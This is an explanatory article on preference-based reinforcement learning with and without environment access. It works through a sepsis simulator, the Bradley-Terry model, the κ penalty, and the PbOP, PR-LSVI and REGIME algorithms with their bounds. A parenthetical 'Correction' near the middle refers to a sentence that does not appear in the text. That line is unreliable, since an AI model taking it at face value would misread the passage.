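# Preference elicitation for offline reinforcement learning, compared with online methods

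## Learning from comparisons, with and without access to the environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the learner, searches for a way of making sequences of decisions that earns as much reward as possible over time. In the classical version, a designer specifies in advance how much reward each outcome earns, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do that. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and the learner infers what to aim for from many such answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The broader term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", now familiar from the training of chatbots, came later.

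Answering takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs the person compares. *Preference elicitation* means choosing the pairs and collecting the answers, and each pair shown to a person is a *query*. Most methods choose queries in the *online setting*, where the learner can act in the real environment and observe the results. In the *offline setting*, the learner has only a fixed set of records of what others did. It cannot try actions in the environment, but it may still be able to query a person.

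### States, actions and trajectories

Trying out drug combinations on patients with sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, could kill them, but hospitals have records of past treatment and clinicians who can judge those records. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) test their method on a simplified version of this problem, using a simulator that Oberst and Sontag published in 2019.

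A *state* describes the patient at one moment. The simulator has 1,440 states, based on readings such as heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and on whether the patient has diabetes. An *action* switches each of three treatments on or off: antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. That makes eight possible actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

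The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. In the simulator, antibiotics bring a high heart rate back to normal with probability 0.5. Vasopressors bring low blood pressure back to normal with probability 0.7 if the patient has no diabetes. In a diabetic patient, they bring it back to normal with probability 0.5 and raise it too high with probability 0.4.

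A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in an episode or a segment of one. Here, an episode is up to 20 steps of one patient's stay. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards, though some authors give later rewards less weight. The simulator's reward is +1 if the patient survives, −1 if the patient dies and 0 at every other step. A policy's *expected return* is its average return over the chance events in the dynamics, and the best policy has the highest expected return. The *suboptimality* of a learned policy is the best policy's expected return minus the learned policy's, both in the real environment.

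The records come from some *behaviour policy*, which the learner often does not know. In a hospital, this policy is whatever the doctors happened to do. Pace and colleagues generate 10,000 episodes from a near-optimal policy with some random noise. At 20 steps each, these episodes contain at most 200,000 transitions. With 1,440 states and eight actions, there are 11,520 combinations, so even a perfectly even spread would give only about 17 observations per combination, and a competent doctor's choices are far from evenly spread. The data's *coverage* of a given policy is how well they represent the states and actions that policy would visit, and it can be close to zero for treatments that doctors rarely choose.

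### From answers to a reward function

In the preference-based version of the problem the learner never sees the +1 or the −1. A clinician looks at two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and says which patient fared better. To get from such answers to a reward function R, the learner needs an assumption about how people answer, and nearly everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

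The sigmoid function σ converts the difference in return between two trajectories into the probability that a person prefers the first. Equal returns give 0.5, and a first return that is higher by 1 gives 0.73. In the simulator, the returns of a patient who survives and one who dies differ by 2, which gives 0.88, so a clinician who followed this model would prefer the dead patient's trajectory 12 times in 100. That error rate is implausibly high. It depends on the scale of the rewards, and multiplying them all by 2.5 reduces it to less than 1 in 100.

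The zero point of the scale, by contrast, is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every return leaves the differences between returns unchanged, so no set of answers can determine the constant. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) notes this for reward models in general. The constant does not affect the choice of policy, because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

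The learner then fits R by *maximum likelihood*: it picks the reward function under which the answers it received were most probable. Write o = 1 if the person chose τ₁ and o = 0 if the person chose τ₂. The learner maximizes, over all candidate reward functions, the sum over queries of

o · log σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) + (1 − o) · log σ(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)).

In practice R is often a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action. The program adds up those numbers along each trajectory, converts the difference between the two totals into a probability, and adjusts the network to make the observed answers more probable. Suppose ten clinicians judge the same pair and seven prefer the first trajectory. For that pair alone, the best fit sets σ(difference) to 0.7, so the difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If all ten prefer the first, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows,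 so there is no finite best fit. The guarantees in Pace and colleagues' paper and in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) rule this out by assuming a cap on returns, R_max.

One answer constrains only the difference between two sums of up to twenty rewards, so it does not show which step made the second patient's course worse. The fit can divide credit among steps only because different trajectories share states and actions, which lets many overlapping comparisons jointly constrain the individual rewards. With few answers, many reward functions fit almost equally well. Both groups therefore keep a *confidence set* of every reward function whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. With a suitable margin, the set contains the true function with high probability.

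### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At the flat ends, a large change in the difference of returns barely changes the probability of an answer, so the answers give little information about the difference. In the theory, κ (kappa) measures this effect. It is the largest value of 1/σ′, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, over all differences the cap allows. For this function, 1/σ′(x) equals e^x + 2 + e^(−x), which gives the following values.

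| Largest difference in return | Probability that the person prefers the better trajectory | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

κ is an exchange rate between two kinds of error. What the learner can estimate directly is a probability, from the share of people who chose each side. What it needs is a difference in return, and converting one into the other multiplies the error by up to κ. Near an even split, misjudging the probability by one percentage point misjudges the difference by 0.04. If the true difference is 5, underestimating the probability by the same percentage point brings the estimate down to about 4.1, and overestimating it by a point gives a number above 1, which matches no difference at all.

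In the guarantees of Zhan and colleagues and of Pace and colleagues, the suboptimality due to errors in the estimated reward is proportional to κ divided by the square root of the number of answers. Keeping the same absolute accuracy when κ rises from 5.1 to 150 therefore takes almost 900 times as many answers. This is a worst-case figure and probably pessimistic. Shen and colleagues use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a single answer, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the first item. By that measure, estimating a difference of 5 as precisely as a difference of 1 takes about 30 times as many answers, not 900.

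Thirty times is still a lot. Shen and colleagues compare it to chess, where an onlooker learns almost nothing about either player's strength from a match between a world champion and a beginner. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) makes the same point about ranking players from match results, where the information in a game shrinks exponentially with the gap in skill. Besides looking for comparisons close to a coin toss, the learner should consider how much the two items differ in their features, because the formula of Shen and colleagues multiplies p(1 − p) by a measure of that difference. Comparing two identical trajectories therefore provides no information, even though the answers split evenly.

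The harm from κ thus depends partly on which comparisons the learner requests. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for language models, where one response is often plainly right and another plainly wrong. Several earlier methods compare the current model's response with that of a weaker reference model. The current response then wins almost every time, whether or not it is good, so the answers give little guidance for improving it. The paper's algorithm instead periodically replaces the reference model with its own latest policy, which keeps the comparisons close. The number of samples it needs provably grows polynomially with R_max, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially. A learner that must pick both trajectories from old hospital records cannot generate new responses in this way and can only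 compare trajectories already in the records.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that an even split in answers means a small difference in reward. People have limited time and attention, so a large difference that is hard to notice can also produce answers near 50–50. Two patients' charts may look alike to a hurried clinician even though one shows the first signs of organ failure. Xing's model multiplies the Bradley-Terry reward difference by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair. In a three-item example, the majority answers correctly on every pair, yet the fitted rewards rank the second-best item first. Votes on chatbot responses also contain more cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than sampling noise would explain, and no reward function can reproduce a cycle. Most of the theory assumes the problem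 away, apparently as too small a detail. Pace and colleagues generate answers from the environment's true reward function, so their experiments cannot show how much inattention would matter.

(Correction: the garbled sentence above that begins "The objection seems" should read "Most of the theory simply assumes this objection away.")

### Two unknowns and two permissions

A policy's expected return depends on the reward function and the transition dynamics, both unknown to the learner, which learns about them from different data. Answers to queries inform it about the reward but not the transition dynamics. For example, when a clinician prefers one patient's course to another's, that choice does not convey how likely either course was under the treatment given, though the clinician may know a great deal about this.

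The learner can learn about the dynamics only from observed transitions. It fits a *transition model* to them, again by maximum likelihood, which amounts to counting when there are few states. If the records show 200 patients with a high heart rate who received antibiotics, and 96 of them had a normal heart rate at the next step, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.48. These counts cannot show whether a normal heart rate is desirable if it comes with high blood pressure. The bounds of Pace and colleagues on suboptimality therefore have two terms, one that shrinks with the number of recorded transitions and another that shrinks with the number of queries.

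The data a learner can still gather depends on whether it may act in the environment and whether it may query a person. These permissions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | May query a person | May not query a person |
|---|---|---|
| May act | Treat patients, observe the results, ask clinicians to compare them | Fit a reward function to old answers, then learn by treating patients |
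| May not act | Study old records, ask clinicians new questions | Study old records and old answers |

A learner that can both ask for comparisons and act in the environment can use the generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. It generates queries, refits the reward function to the answers, improves the policy, runs it to produce new trajectories, and repeats. Each round provides information about both the reward and how the environment behaves. If a policy looks good only because the learner has misjudged a drug's effect, running the policy exposes the mistake.

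A learner that can act in its environment but cannot ask people for new comparisons has only a fixed set of answers to learn from. Early work on language models used this setup. Chen and colleagues call it "offline" because people had given all their answers before training began, even though the model could generate unlimited new text. In the work on sepsis and robots, "offline" refers to access to the environment instead, so a method that is offline in one sense may be online in the other.

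Zhan and colleagues study the case where the learner can neither query nor act, and has only recorded trajectories and the answers that came with them. Pace and colleagues formalize the remaining case, where the learner may query but not act. This case fits the hospital well, since a clinician can compare charts at no risk to any patient. It is also the least explored, and Pace and colleagues found only one earlier strategy for it, which takes its queries directly from the recorded trajectories. *OPRIDE* (2026) is a more recent method for querying within a fixed dataset.

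### Four choices that describe a method

Four choices distinguish the methods from one another.

1. Where the compared trajectories come from. The learner can produce them in the real environment, take them from the records, or generate *simulated rollouts* by running a policy in its transition model. In the sepsis case a simulated rollout is the chart of a patient who never existed. Pace and colleagues see an advantage in this where privacy rules restrict access to real charts. The risk is that a poor model produces a course that no real patient could follow.

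2. How the method selects pairs. It can draw them at random. *Uncertainty-based selection* picks the pair on which the plausible reward functions disagree most. *Policy-based selection* picks pairs that help to decide which of the plausibly optimal policies is best. The difference shows when the reward functions disagree about two reckless treatment plans: uncertainty-based selection may spend a query on them, while policy-based selection passes them over if no plausibly optimal policy would follow either.

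3. What the method does with uncertainty about the dynamics. *Optimism* judges a policy by the best value it has under any model in the confidence set, which draws the learner towards what it has not yet tried. *Pessimism* judges a policy by the worst such value, which suits a learner that cannot go and check. A method can also ignore the uncertainty and trust its best estimate.

4. How the method computes the final policy. It can maximize expected return under the best-fitting reward function, or it can guard against errors by maximizing the worst-case return over the confidence sets. It also needs somewhere to do the maximizing. An online learner can practise in the environment itself, whereas the offline methods of Zhan and colleagues and of Pace and colleagues plan in a transition model, whose errors then pass into the policy unless the method allows for them.

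## Optimistic queries in the real environment (PbOP)

A learner that can both act and query a person has to decide what to try and what to ask. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), that makes both decisions with one calculation. In each episode, PbOP picks two policies, runs both in the real environment and shows the person the two resulting trajectories.

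PbOP learns a preference function p(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, rather than starting from a reward function. Its main assumption about the person is that some policy, π\*, wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. As long as such a policy exists, the preference function may follow the Bradley-Terry model or contain cycles among single trajectories, which no reward function can reproduce.

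### One episode, step by step

At the start of episode k, the learner has k − 1 answers, each again coded as o = 1 or o = 0. It picks p̂ from a class of candidate preference functions p to minimize the sum of (p(τ₁, τ₂) − o)² over past queries.

The learner also fits the transition model by least squares. It gives every state a score V between 0 and 1 and fits the model to predict the average score of the next state. If V is 1 for states with normal blood pressure and 0 for the rest, that average is the probability that the next state has normal blood pressure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V would be the current estimate of future reward. PbOP has no rewards to estimate this from, so for each state and action it uses the V for which the plausible transition models' predictions differ most.

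Next come the confidence sets. The learner keeps every preference function whose predictions on past queries differ from those of p̂ by a total squared amount of at most

β = 8 log(2KN/δ),

where K is the number of episodes, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and N is the *covering number*, which is how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class to within 1/K. It does the same for transition models. With high probability the true preference function and the true dynamics stay in their sets throughout.

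The width of each set gives a bonus that measures the learner's uncertainty. The preference bonus b_pref(τ₁, τ₂) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two plausible preference functions assign to the same pair. If one function gives a 0.8 probability that a clinician prefers the first chart and another gives 0.3, the bonus is at least 0.5. The transition bonus b_dyn(s, a) is the largest gap, over all scores V, between two plausible models' predictions after action a in state s. A trajectory's transition bonus, b_dyn(τ), is the sum of the bonuses at its steps.

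The learner then works out which policies may still be optimal. It keeps a policy π if, against every rival π₀, the average of

p̂(τ, τ₀) + b_pref(τ, τ₀) + b_dyn(τ) + b_dyn(τ₀)

is at least 1/2, where τ and τ₀ are simulated rollouts of π and π₀ in the fitted transition model. Suppose a treatment plan has an estimated 0.35 chance of beating the standard one, with an average preference bonus of 0.10 and transition bonuses of 0.04 and 0.03. The total is 0.52, so the plan survives that comparison. If further data shrink the three bonuses to 0.10 in all, the total is 0.45 and the plan drops out, since losing to a single rival is enough.

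The best policy, π\*, passes this test with high probability because the bonuses cover both errors that could eliminate it. The first error comes from using simulated rollouts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues bound it by replacing the real dynamics with the model one step at a time. Each replacement changes the predicted chance of winning by at most that step's transition bonus. The preference bonus bounds the second error, which comes from using p̂ instead of the true preference function. Since π\*'s true chance of winning is at least 1/2, its estimated chance plus the bonuses is also at least 1/2.

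From the surviving policies, the learner picks the two that maximize the average of

b_pref(τ₁, τ₂) + b_dyn(τ₁) + b_dyn(τ₂).

It runs each of them once in the real environment, and the person compares the results.

The transition bonus is thus added twice. It first helps a poorly understood policy remain a candidate for the best policy, and then makes the learner more likely to run it. This optimism about the dynamics is safe for learning because the learner goes on to collect the missing data. In a hospital, it may not be safe for patients, because the rule would favour, among the treatments that might be best, those the learner knows least about.

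Each PbOP episode produces a pair of trajectories that serves as both the query and new data on the dynamics. With 20 steps per trajectory, an episode in the sepsis simulator yields one answer and up to 40 observed transitions. However, PbOP maximizes the sum of the bonuses, so it may choose a pair almost entirely because the dynamics are uncertain. The clinician must still compare the two charts, even if the answer is predictable.

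### Regret, and what "best" means

*Regret* adds up how much worse the learner did than the best policy over the whole course of learning. Suboptimality, by contrast, concerns only the policy at the end. For PbOP, with p(π\*, π) as the probability that π\* beats π, regret after K episodes is the sum over episodes of

(p(π\*, π₁) − 1/2) + (p(π\*, π₂) − 1/2),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two policies that the learner ran. If π\* would beat each of them 60% of the time, the episode adds 0.2.

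This regret is measured in comparisons won, and the policy that wins the most comparisons need not have the highest expected return. Suppose treatment A always has a return of 0, while B has a return of 10 with probability 0.4 and −5 with probability 0.6. B has the higher expected return, 1, but a clinician who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers B's trajectory only about 40% of the time, so PbOP would settle on A. This can't happen when there are only two possible outcomes, such as survival and death, because the policy with the higher expected return then also wins more often. With more than two outcomes, a small regret for PbOP does not by itself guarantee a small suboptimality.

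An earlier analysis, *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), avoids this gap. It gives each trajectory a score that is linear in known features, and measures regret by the policies' expected scores. Its algorithm keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats and searches among them for the most uncertain pair, a two-part design that PbOP inherits. It also adds its transition bonuses rather than subtracting them. These bonuses depend on simple counts, so an action that the learner has tried 400 times in a state gets about half the bonus of one it has tried 100 times.

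Counting requires more episodes when there are many states. One term in Pacchiano and colleagues' regret bound for unknown dynamics is H|S|√(|A|dTH), where H is the episode length, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, d is the number of features and T is the number of episodes. For the sepsis simulator, with 20 steps, 1,440 states, eight actions and a single feature, this term falls below 1 per episode only after about 130 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Returns in the simulator range from −1 to 1, so the bound is of little use before then. A real learner would presumably need far fewer episodes, but the bound does not guarantee this.

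### The bound and the Eluder dimension

PbOP's bound has no explicit dependence on the number of states. With logarithmic factors in K left out, it is of the order of

√(d_dyn · H · K · log(N_dyn/δ)) + √(d_pref · K · log(N_pref/δ)).

The first term is the regret from learning the dynamics, and the second is the regret from learning the preferences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues summarize the two terms as poly(dH)·√K, which is √K times a polynomial in the complexity d and the episode length H. Regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

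The proof depends on the learner choosing the most exploratory pair of policies. Each policy that the learner runs has passed the test against π\*, so its shortfall is at most a few bonuses. Since π\* is also in the set, no pair that includes it can have larger bonuses than the chosen pair. The regret of an episode is therefore at most a constant times the bonuses of the two policies the learner runs. The proof then uses the *Eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, to show that the bonuses cannot stay large for long. This dimension appears in the bound as d_dyn and d_pref.

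*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) informally describes the Eluder dimension as the number of times a new input can still surprise a learner that predicts well on all the earlier ones. Formally, an input x is *α-independent* of earlier inputs if two functions in the class nearly agree on those inputs (the squared differences sum to at most α²) but differ by at least α on x. The Eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which, for a single α′ ≥ α, every input is α′-independent of those before it.

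For functions that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, because a learner that has seen inputs in d linearly independent directions can work out the rest. In a lookup table, the value at one input reveals nothing about the others, so the dimension can be as large as the number of inputs, the general upper limit given in Osband and Van Roy's *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). If PbOP's transition model is a table, d_dyn therefore grows with the number of states. PbOP handles large state spaces efficiently only when someone supplies a compact description of the dynamics.

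The Eluder dimension is also defined by the least helpful order of inputs. For example, a drug might become toxic at one of 100 dose levels, or at none of them. A learner that tests doses from the lowest upwards can find each one harmless and still not know whether the next is toxic, so the sequence of possible surprises is 100 long. It would find the threshold in seven tests if it started in the middle and halved the range each time. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses threshold functions like these to distinguish the Eluder dimension from a related measure that ignores order.

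They also prove, more importantly for practice, that passing a linear function through a rectified linear unit (a common neural-network component that replaces negative numbers with zero) can make the Eluder dimension exponentially larger than the number of features. The PbOP bound is therefore weaker for neural networks than the phrase "general function approximation" in the paper's full title suggests.

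The flat ends of the sigmoid also weaken PbOP's regret bound. For a preference function that applies a sigmoid to d features, the bound on the Eluder dimension is proportional to d·r², where r is the ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest. That ratio is κ/4, so the preference term in the regret grows in proportion to κ, the same dependence as in the guarantees of Zhan and colleagues and of Pace and colleagues.

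Part of this penalty may come from the proof technique. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and Robertson, 2026) shows that the standard analysis cannot produce bounds that shrink when the best policy's cost is small. It removes κ from the leading term by measuring the eluder dimension only in a small neighbourhood of the true model. Its reinforcement learning result is for observed rewards or costs, so it does not yet improve the bound for preferences.

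### How close to optimal

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the linear case, where both the transition probabilities and the preference probability are linear in known features. Let d_dyn and d_pref now stand for the numbers of features. For any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of

d_dyn·√K + d_pref·√K.

PbOP's bound in this case is d_dyn·√(HK) + d_pref·√K, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The two bounds match except for a factor of √H in the first term, which is about 4.5 for 20-step episodes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conjecture that a sharper analysis would remove this factor.

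The argument uses a problem in which the learner gets a yes-or-no mark for each trajectory. The learner can turn these marks into comparisons by preferring the trajectory with the better mark and tossing a coin when the marks are equal. Any good algorithm for preferences would therefore also solve this problem, so the known limits on it carry over to learning from preferences. The linear case leaves out the Bradley-Terry model, in which the preference probability is a sigmoid of the features, so the claim of near-optimality does not extend to the preference model that most of the field uses.

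The paper also considers running n policies per episode and having the person compare every pair of trajectories, so five trajectories give ten comparisons. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term shrinks by a factor of √n. The dynamics term does not change, because extra comparisons of the same trajectories add no transitions.

### Why PbOP cannot run as written

To test whether a policy may be optimal, PbOP compares it with all the others. The sepsis simulator has 8^1440 (more than 10^1300) deterministic policies that depend only on the patient's current state. PbOP's policy class is even larger because it also includes every policy that uses the entire history. The best action can depend on that history because a person may judge a trajectory by something that no single step contains.

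Ordinary reinforcement learning also faces a huge number of policies, but it avoids searching through them all by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state from the rewards still to come. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, explain why this fails for PbOP and *Dueling RL*. Dynamic programming needs a reward for each step, but the comparisons give information only about whole trajectories. It also optimizes one policy at a time, while these algorithms must search for the two policies whose difference is most informative. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, even when the states fit in a table and each step has its own features.

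Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the inefficiency, and their paper contains proofs but no experiments. Pace and colleagues later built a runnable approximation of PbOP as a baseline for their own method.

### Random noise in place of bonuses

Wu and Sun replace the search over policies with random noise. Their first algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then adds noise to the fitted weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. Every step still has its own reward, so the algorithm can use dynamic programming to compute future values backwards from the last step. It adds noise to these values too, because the dynamics are uncertain, and follows the policy with the highest estimated value. In some episodes the noise raises the estimated value of a poorly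 known treatment enough that the learner tries it. The proof requires this to happen only with some constant probability.

The comparison is with a trajectory from the previous episode's policy. To decide whether to request it, the learner draws pairs of reward functions from the noisy distribution and measures their average disagreement about the difference in return between the two trajectories. It queries the person only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. An episode without a query still supplies data on the dynamics, so the learner, unlike in PbOP, can collect that data without also asking for a preference.

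With ε = T^(−β), for β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β). Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, β = 1/2 gives regret on the order of 1,000, and the learner may query in every episode. With β = 1/4, about 1,000 queries are enough, but regret rises to about 32,000. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound for a simpler problem with one-step decisions, which implies that no algorithm can improve how this tradeoff scales with T.

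The guarantee is also weak because its leading √T term carries a factor of d³. A table for the sepsis simulator needs 11,520 features, and the cube of that is about 1.5 trillion. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. Unlike PbOP, PR-LSVI runs in polynomial time under the Bradley-Terry model, but its bound is no more usable at this scale.

For nonlinear problems they propose PbTS, which uses *Thompson sampling*. The learner draws one reward function and one transition model from its current beliefs, plans as if both were true, and applies the same kind of query test. The regret bound applies to average regret over the prior beliefs, not to the worst case. Computing the updated beliefs is the hard part, so practitioners usually approximate them by training several models on resampled data.

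Wu and Sun also give a practical reason to compare new policies with old ones. Some earlier systems took both trajectories from the same policy. As that policy becomes more deterministic, the two trajectories become more similar, and the person's answers provide almost no information.

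## Exploring first and asking afterwards (REGIME)

PbOP and PR-LSVI need a person on call throughout training, because each answer can change which policies the learner runs next. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove this dependence. Their algorithm, REGIME, explores the environment, chooses and runs every policy it wants compared, and only then collects the answers, all in one batch. Many people can answer in parallel, and engineers can retune the rest of the system without calling them back. (Zhan and Uehara also co-wrote *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which the learner may not act at all.)

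REGIME assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in d known features. Each step has its own weights, so a 20-step episode has 20d unknown weights.

### Exploration without a reward

The first step is *reward-free exploration*, which Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formulated in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The learner collects trajectories without seeing any reward. It must then find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is later given, using only those trajectories.

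For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible. It then runs a random mixture of all these policies and counts the transitions.

The learner can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. These are states that even the policy most likely to reach them reaches with probability below ε/(2|S|H²), where ε is the target accuracy, |S| the number of states and H the number of steps. For the sepsis simulator with ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 1 in 11.5 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the ignored states together contribute at most ε/2 to any policy's expected return.

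REGIME accepts any exploration routine that returns a transition model P̂ with the following guarantee. For every policy π in the class and every step h,

E_π[ ‖P̂_h(·|s,a) − P_h(·|s,a)‖₁ ] ≤ ε′,

where P_h gives the true probabilities of the next state. The norm adds up the absolute errors in these probabilities. If a drug leads to a normal or a high heart rate with probability 0.5 each, and the model has 0.48 and 0.52, the error is 0.04. The average is over the states and actions that π would visit in the real environment. The model may therefore be badly wrong about a state that every policy rarely visits, but no policy can spend much of its time where the model is wrong.

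### Choosing which policies to compare

The learner now uses the model to compute φ̂(π), the expected features of a trajectory under each policy π. It also keeps a matrix Σ, which records the directions that the chosen comparisons already cover. Σ starts as a constant λ times the identity matrix. For two policies whose expected features differ by the vector x, the score is

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x.

The learner picks the pair with the highest score, adds xxᵀ to Σ, and repeats this N times. Each addition lowers the scores of other pairs that differ in a similar direction.

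This example uses two features, the number of steps with normal blood pressure and the number of steps on a ventilator. For simplicity, the weights are the same at every step and λ = 1. Suppose the model's expected features are (8, 2) for treatment plan A, (4, 2) for plan B and (7, 4) for plan C. The scores then change as follows.

| Pair | Difference x | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
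| A and B | (4, 0) | **16** | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| A and C | (1, −2) | 5 | 4.06 | **1.41** |
| B and C | (−3, −2) | 13 | **4.53** | 0.82 |

The learner first compares A and B, which differ most. They differ only in blood pressure, so Σ becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 17 and 1, and comparing them again would add little. Both pairs that include C now score much higher, because no comparison has yet covered ventilation. After the learner compares B and C, the largest remaining gap is between A and C, where a gain in blood pressure goes with less ventilation instead of more.

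This is a form of uncertainty-based selection. With linear rewards, the score is proportional to the square of the range of return differences that the plausible reward functions allow. The score doesn't depend on any answers, so the learner can finish the whole list of queries before anyone compares anything. But this means early answers cannot redirect later queries. Even if the first hundred comparisons show that plan B is hopeless, any remaining queries about B stay on the list.

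### Running the pairs, fitting the reward, planning

The learner runs both policies of each pair once in the real environment, so clinicians compare real courses of treatment rather than simulated rollouts. A single course can differ a lot from the policy's average. For example, plan A might produce 12 normal readings when its average is 8. The proof uses a concentration result from *Dueling RL* to show that these deviations largely average out over many pairs.

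After collecting the batch of answers, the learner fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood. It then returns the policy that maximizes ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩, the policy's expected return under the fitted reward in the learned model. This objective has no penalty for uncertain dynamics, unlike the max-min rule of offline methods.

Plain maximization like this is normally risky, because the search favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose policy A has a true expected return of 0.6 and policy B has 0.3. If the model overestimates B by 0.5 because the data contain few patients treated that way, B scores 0.8 and the search selects it. If the model's estimates are within 0.05 of the true return for every policy, A scores at least 0.55 and B at most 0.35, so the search selects A.

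The general argument takes one line. Fix a reward function, and let V(π) be the true expected return of a policy, V̂(π) its expected return in the model, and e the largest gap between the two for any policy. With π\* as the best policy and π̂ as the one that maximizes V̂,

V(π\*) ≤ V̂(π\*) + e ≤ V̂(π̂) + e ≤ V(π̂) + 2e.

The last inequality requires an accurate value estimate for π̂, but π̂ is not known until the search ends, so the exploration guarantee has to cover every policy in the class.

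Each step adds at most ε′ to the error in the model's distribution over states and actions, so after h steps the error is at most hε′. Over 20 steps these errors sum to at most 210ε′, so with rewards between −1 and 1, an ε′ of 0.00024 keeps the gap e to about 0.05.

Two related methods show that the penalty is optional here. One is Zhan and colleagues' own variant for linear dynamics, which adapts a routine from *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). During exploration, the learner uses its uncertainty bonus as the reward and collects enough episodes that no policy can still earn much bonus. When it later evaluates policies, it *adds* the bonus to their values. This optimism does no harm because the overestimate is at most twice the bonus the policy would collect.

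*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) uses a pessimistic planner that subtracts a bonus after exploration. This lets the paper bound the suboptimality by the uncertainty about the optimal policy alone. Pessimism can therefore still help the analysis after thorough exploration, even though the learner doesn't need it.

### The number of answers

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues guarantees a suboptimality of at most ε with a number of queries of the order of

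κ² d² H⁴ / ε²,

multiplied by λB²R² and logarithmic factors. R is a cap on the length of the feature vectors and B a cap on the length of the weight vectors. The theorem also requires λ to be at least 4HR², so the real dependence on the episode length is H⁵.

With κ = 9.5, two features, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5.8 billion answers even without the extra factors. No hospital could collect that many, so this bound, like the earlier ones, is useful mainly for showing how the required number of answers grows.

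The model must satisfy

ε′ ≤ ε / (6BR√(H⁵ d log N)).

With B = R = 1, the same two features and 20 steps, and a million queries, ε′ must be below 2 × 10⁻⁶. This bound is far stricter than planning alone would require, because errors in the model also distort the choice of pairs.

The formula for the number of answers does not include the number of states. The proof bounds the suboptimality due to the reward by a product of two factors. The first is the largest remaining difference between two policies, as measured by the score. This difference must shrink as N grows, because the scores of the chosen pairs total at most 2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd)). With 40 weights and 10,000 queries, the average score is at most 0.044. The second factor is the error in the fitted weights, which depends on the number of weights and on κ. Neither factor grows with the complexity of the dynamics, so more complex dynamics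 require more exploration but not more answers.

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with *Dueling RL*, which requires an answer for every pair of trajectories. Leaving out B, R, H and logarithms, both methods need about (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε² pairs, but REGIME needs only κ²d²/ε² answers. In the sepsis simulator with ten features and κ = 9.5, *Dueling RL* needs about 18,000 times as many answers as REGIME.

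That advantage depends on a compact description of the reward. If the features are a table with one entry for each of the 11,520 state-action pairs, d is 11,520 and the ratio falls to about 17. The number of answers then grows with the number of states, because d does.

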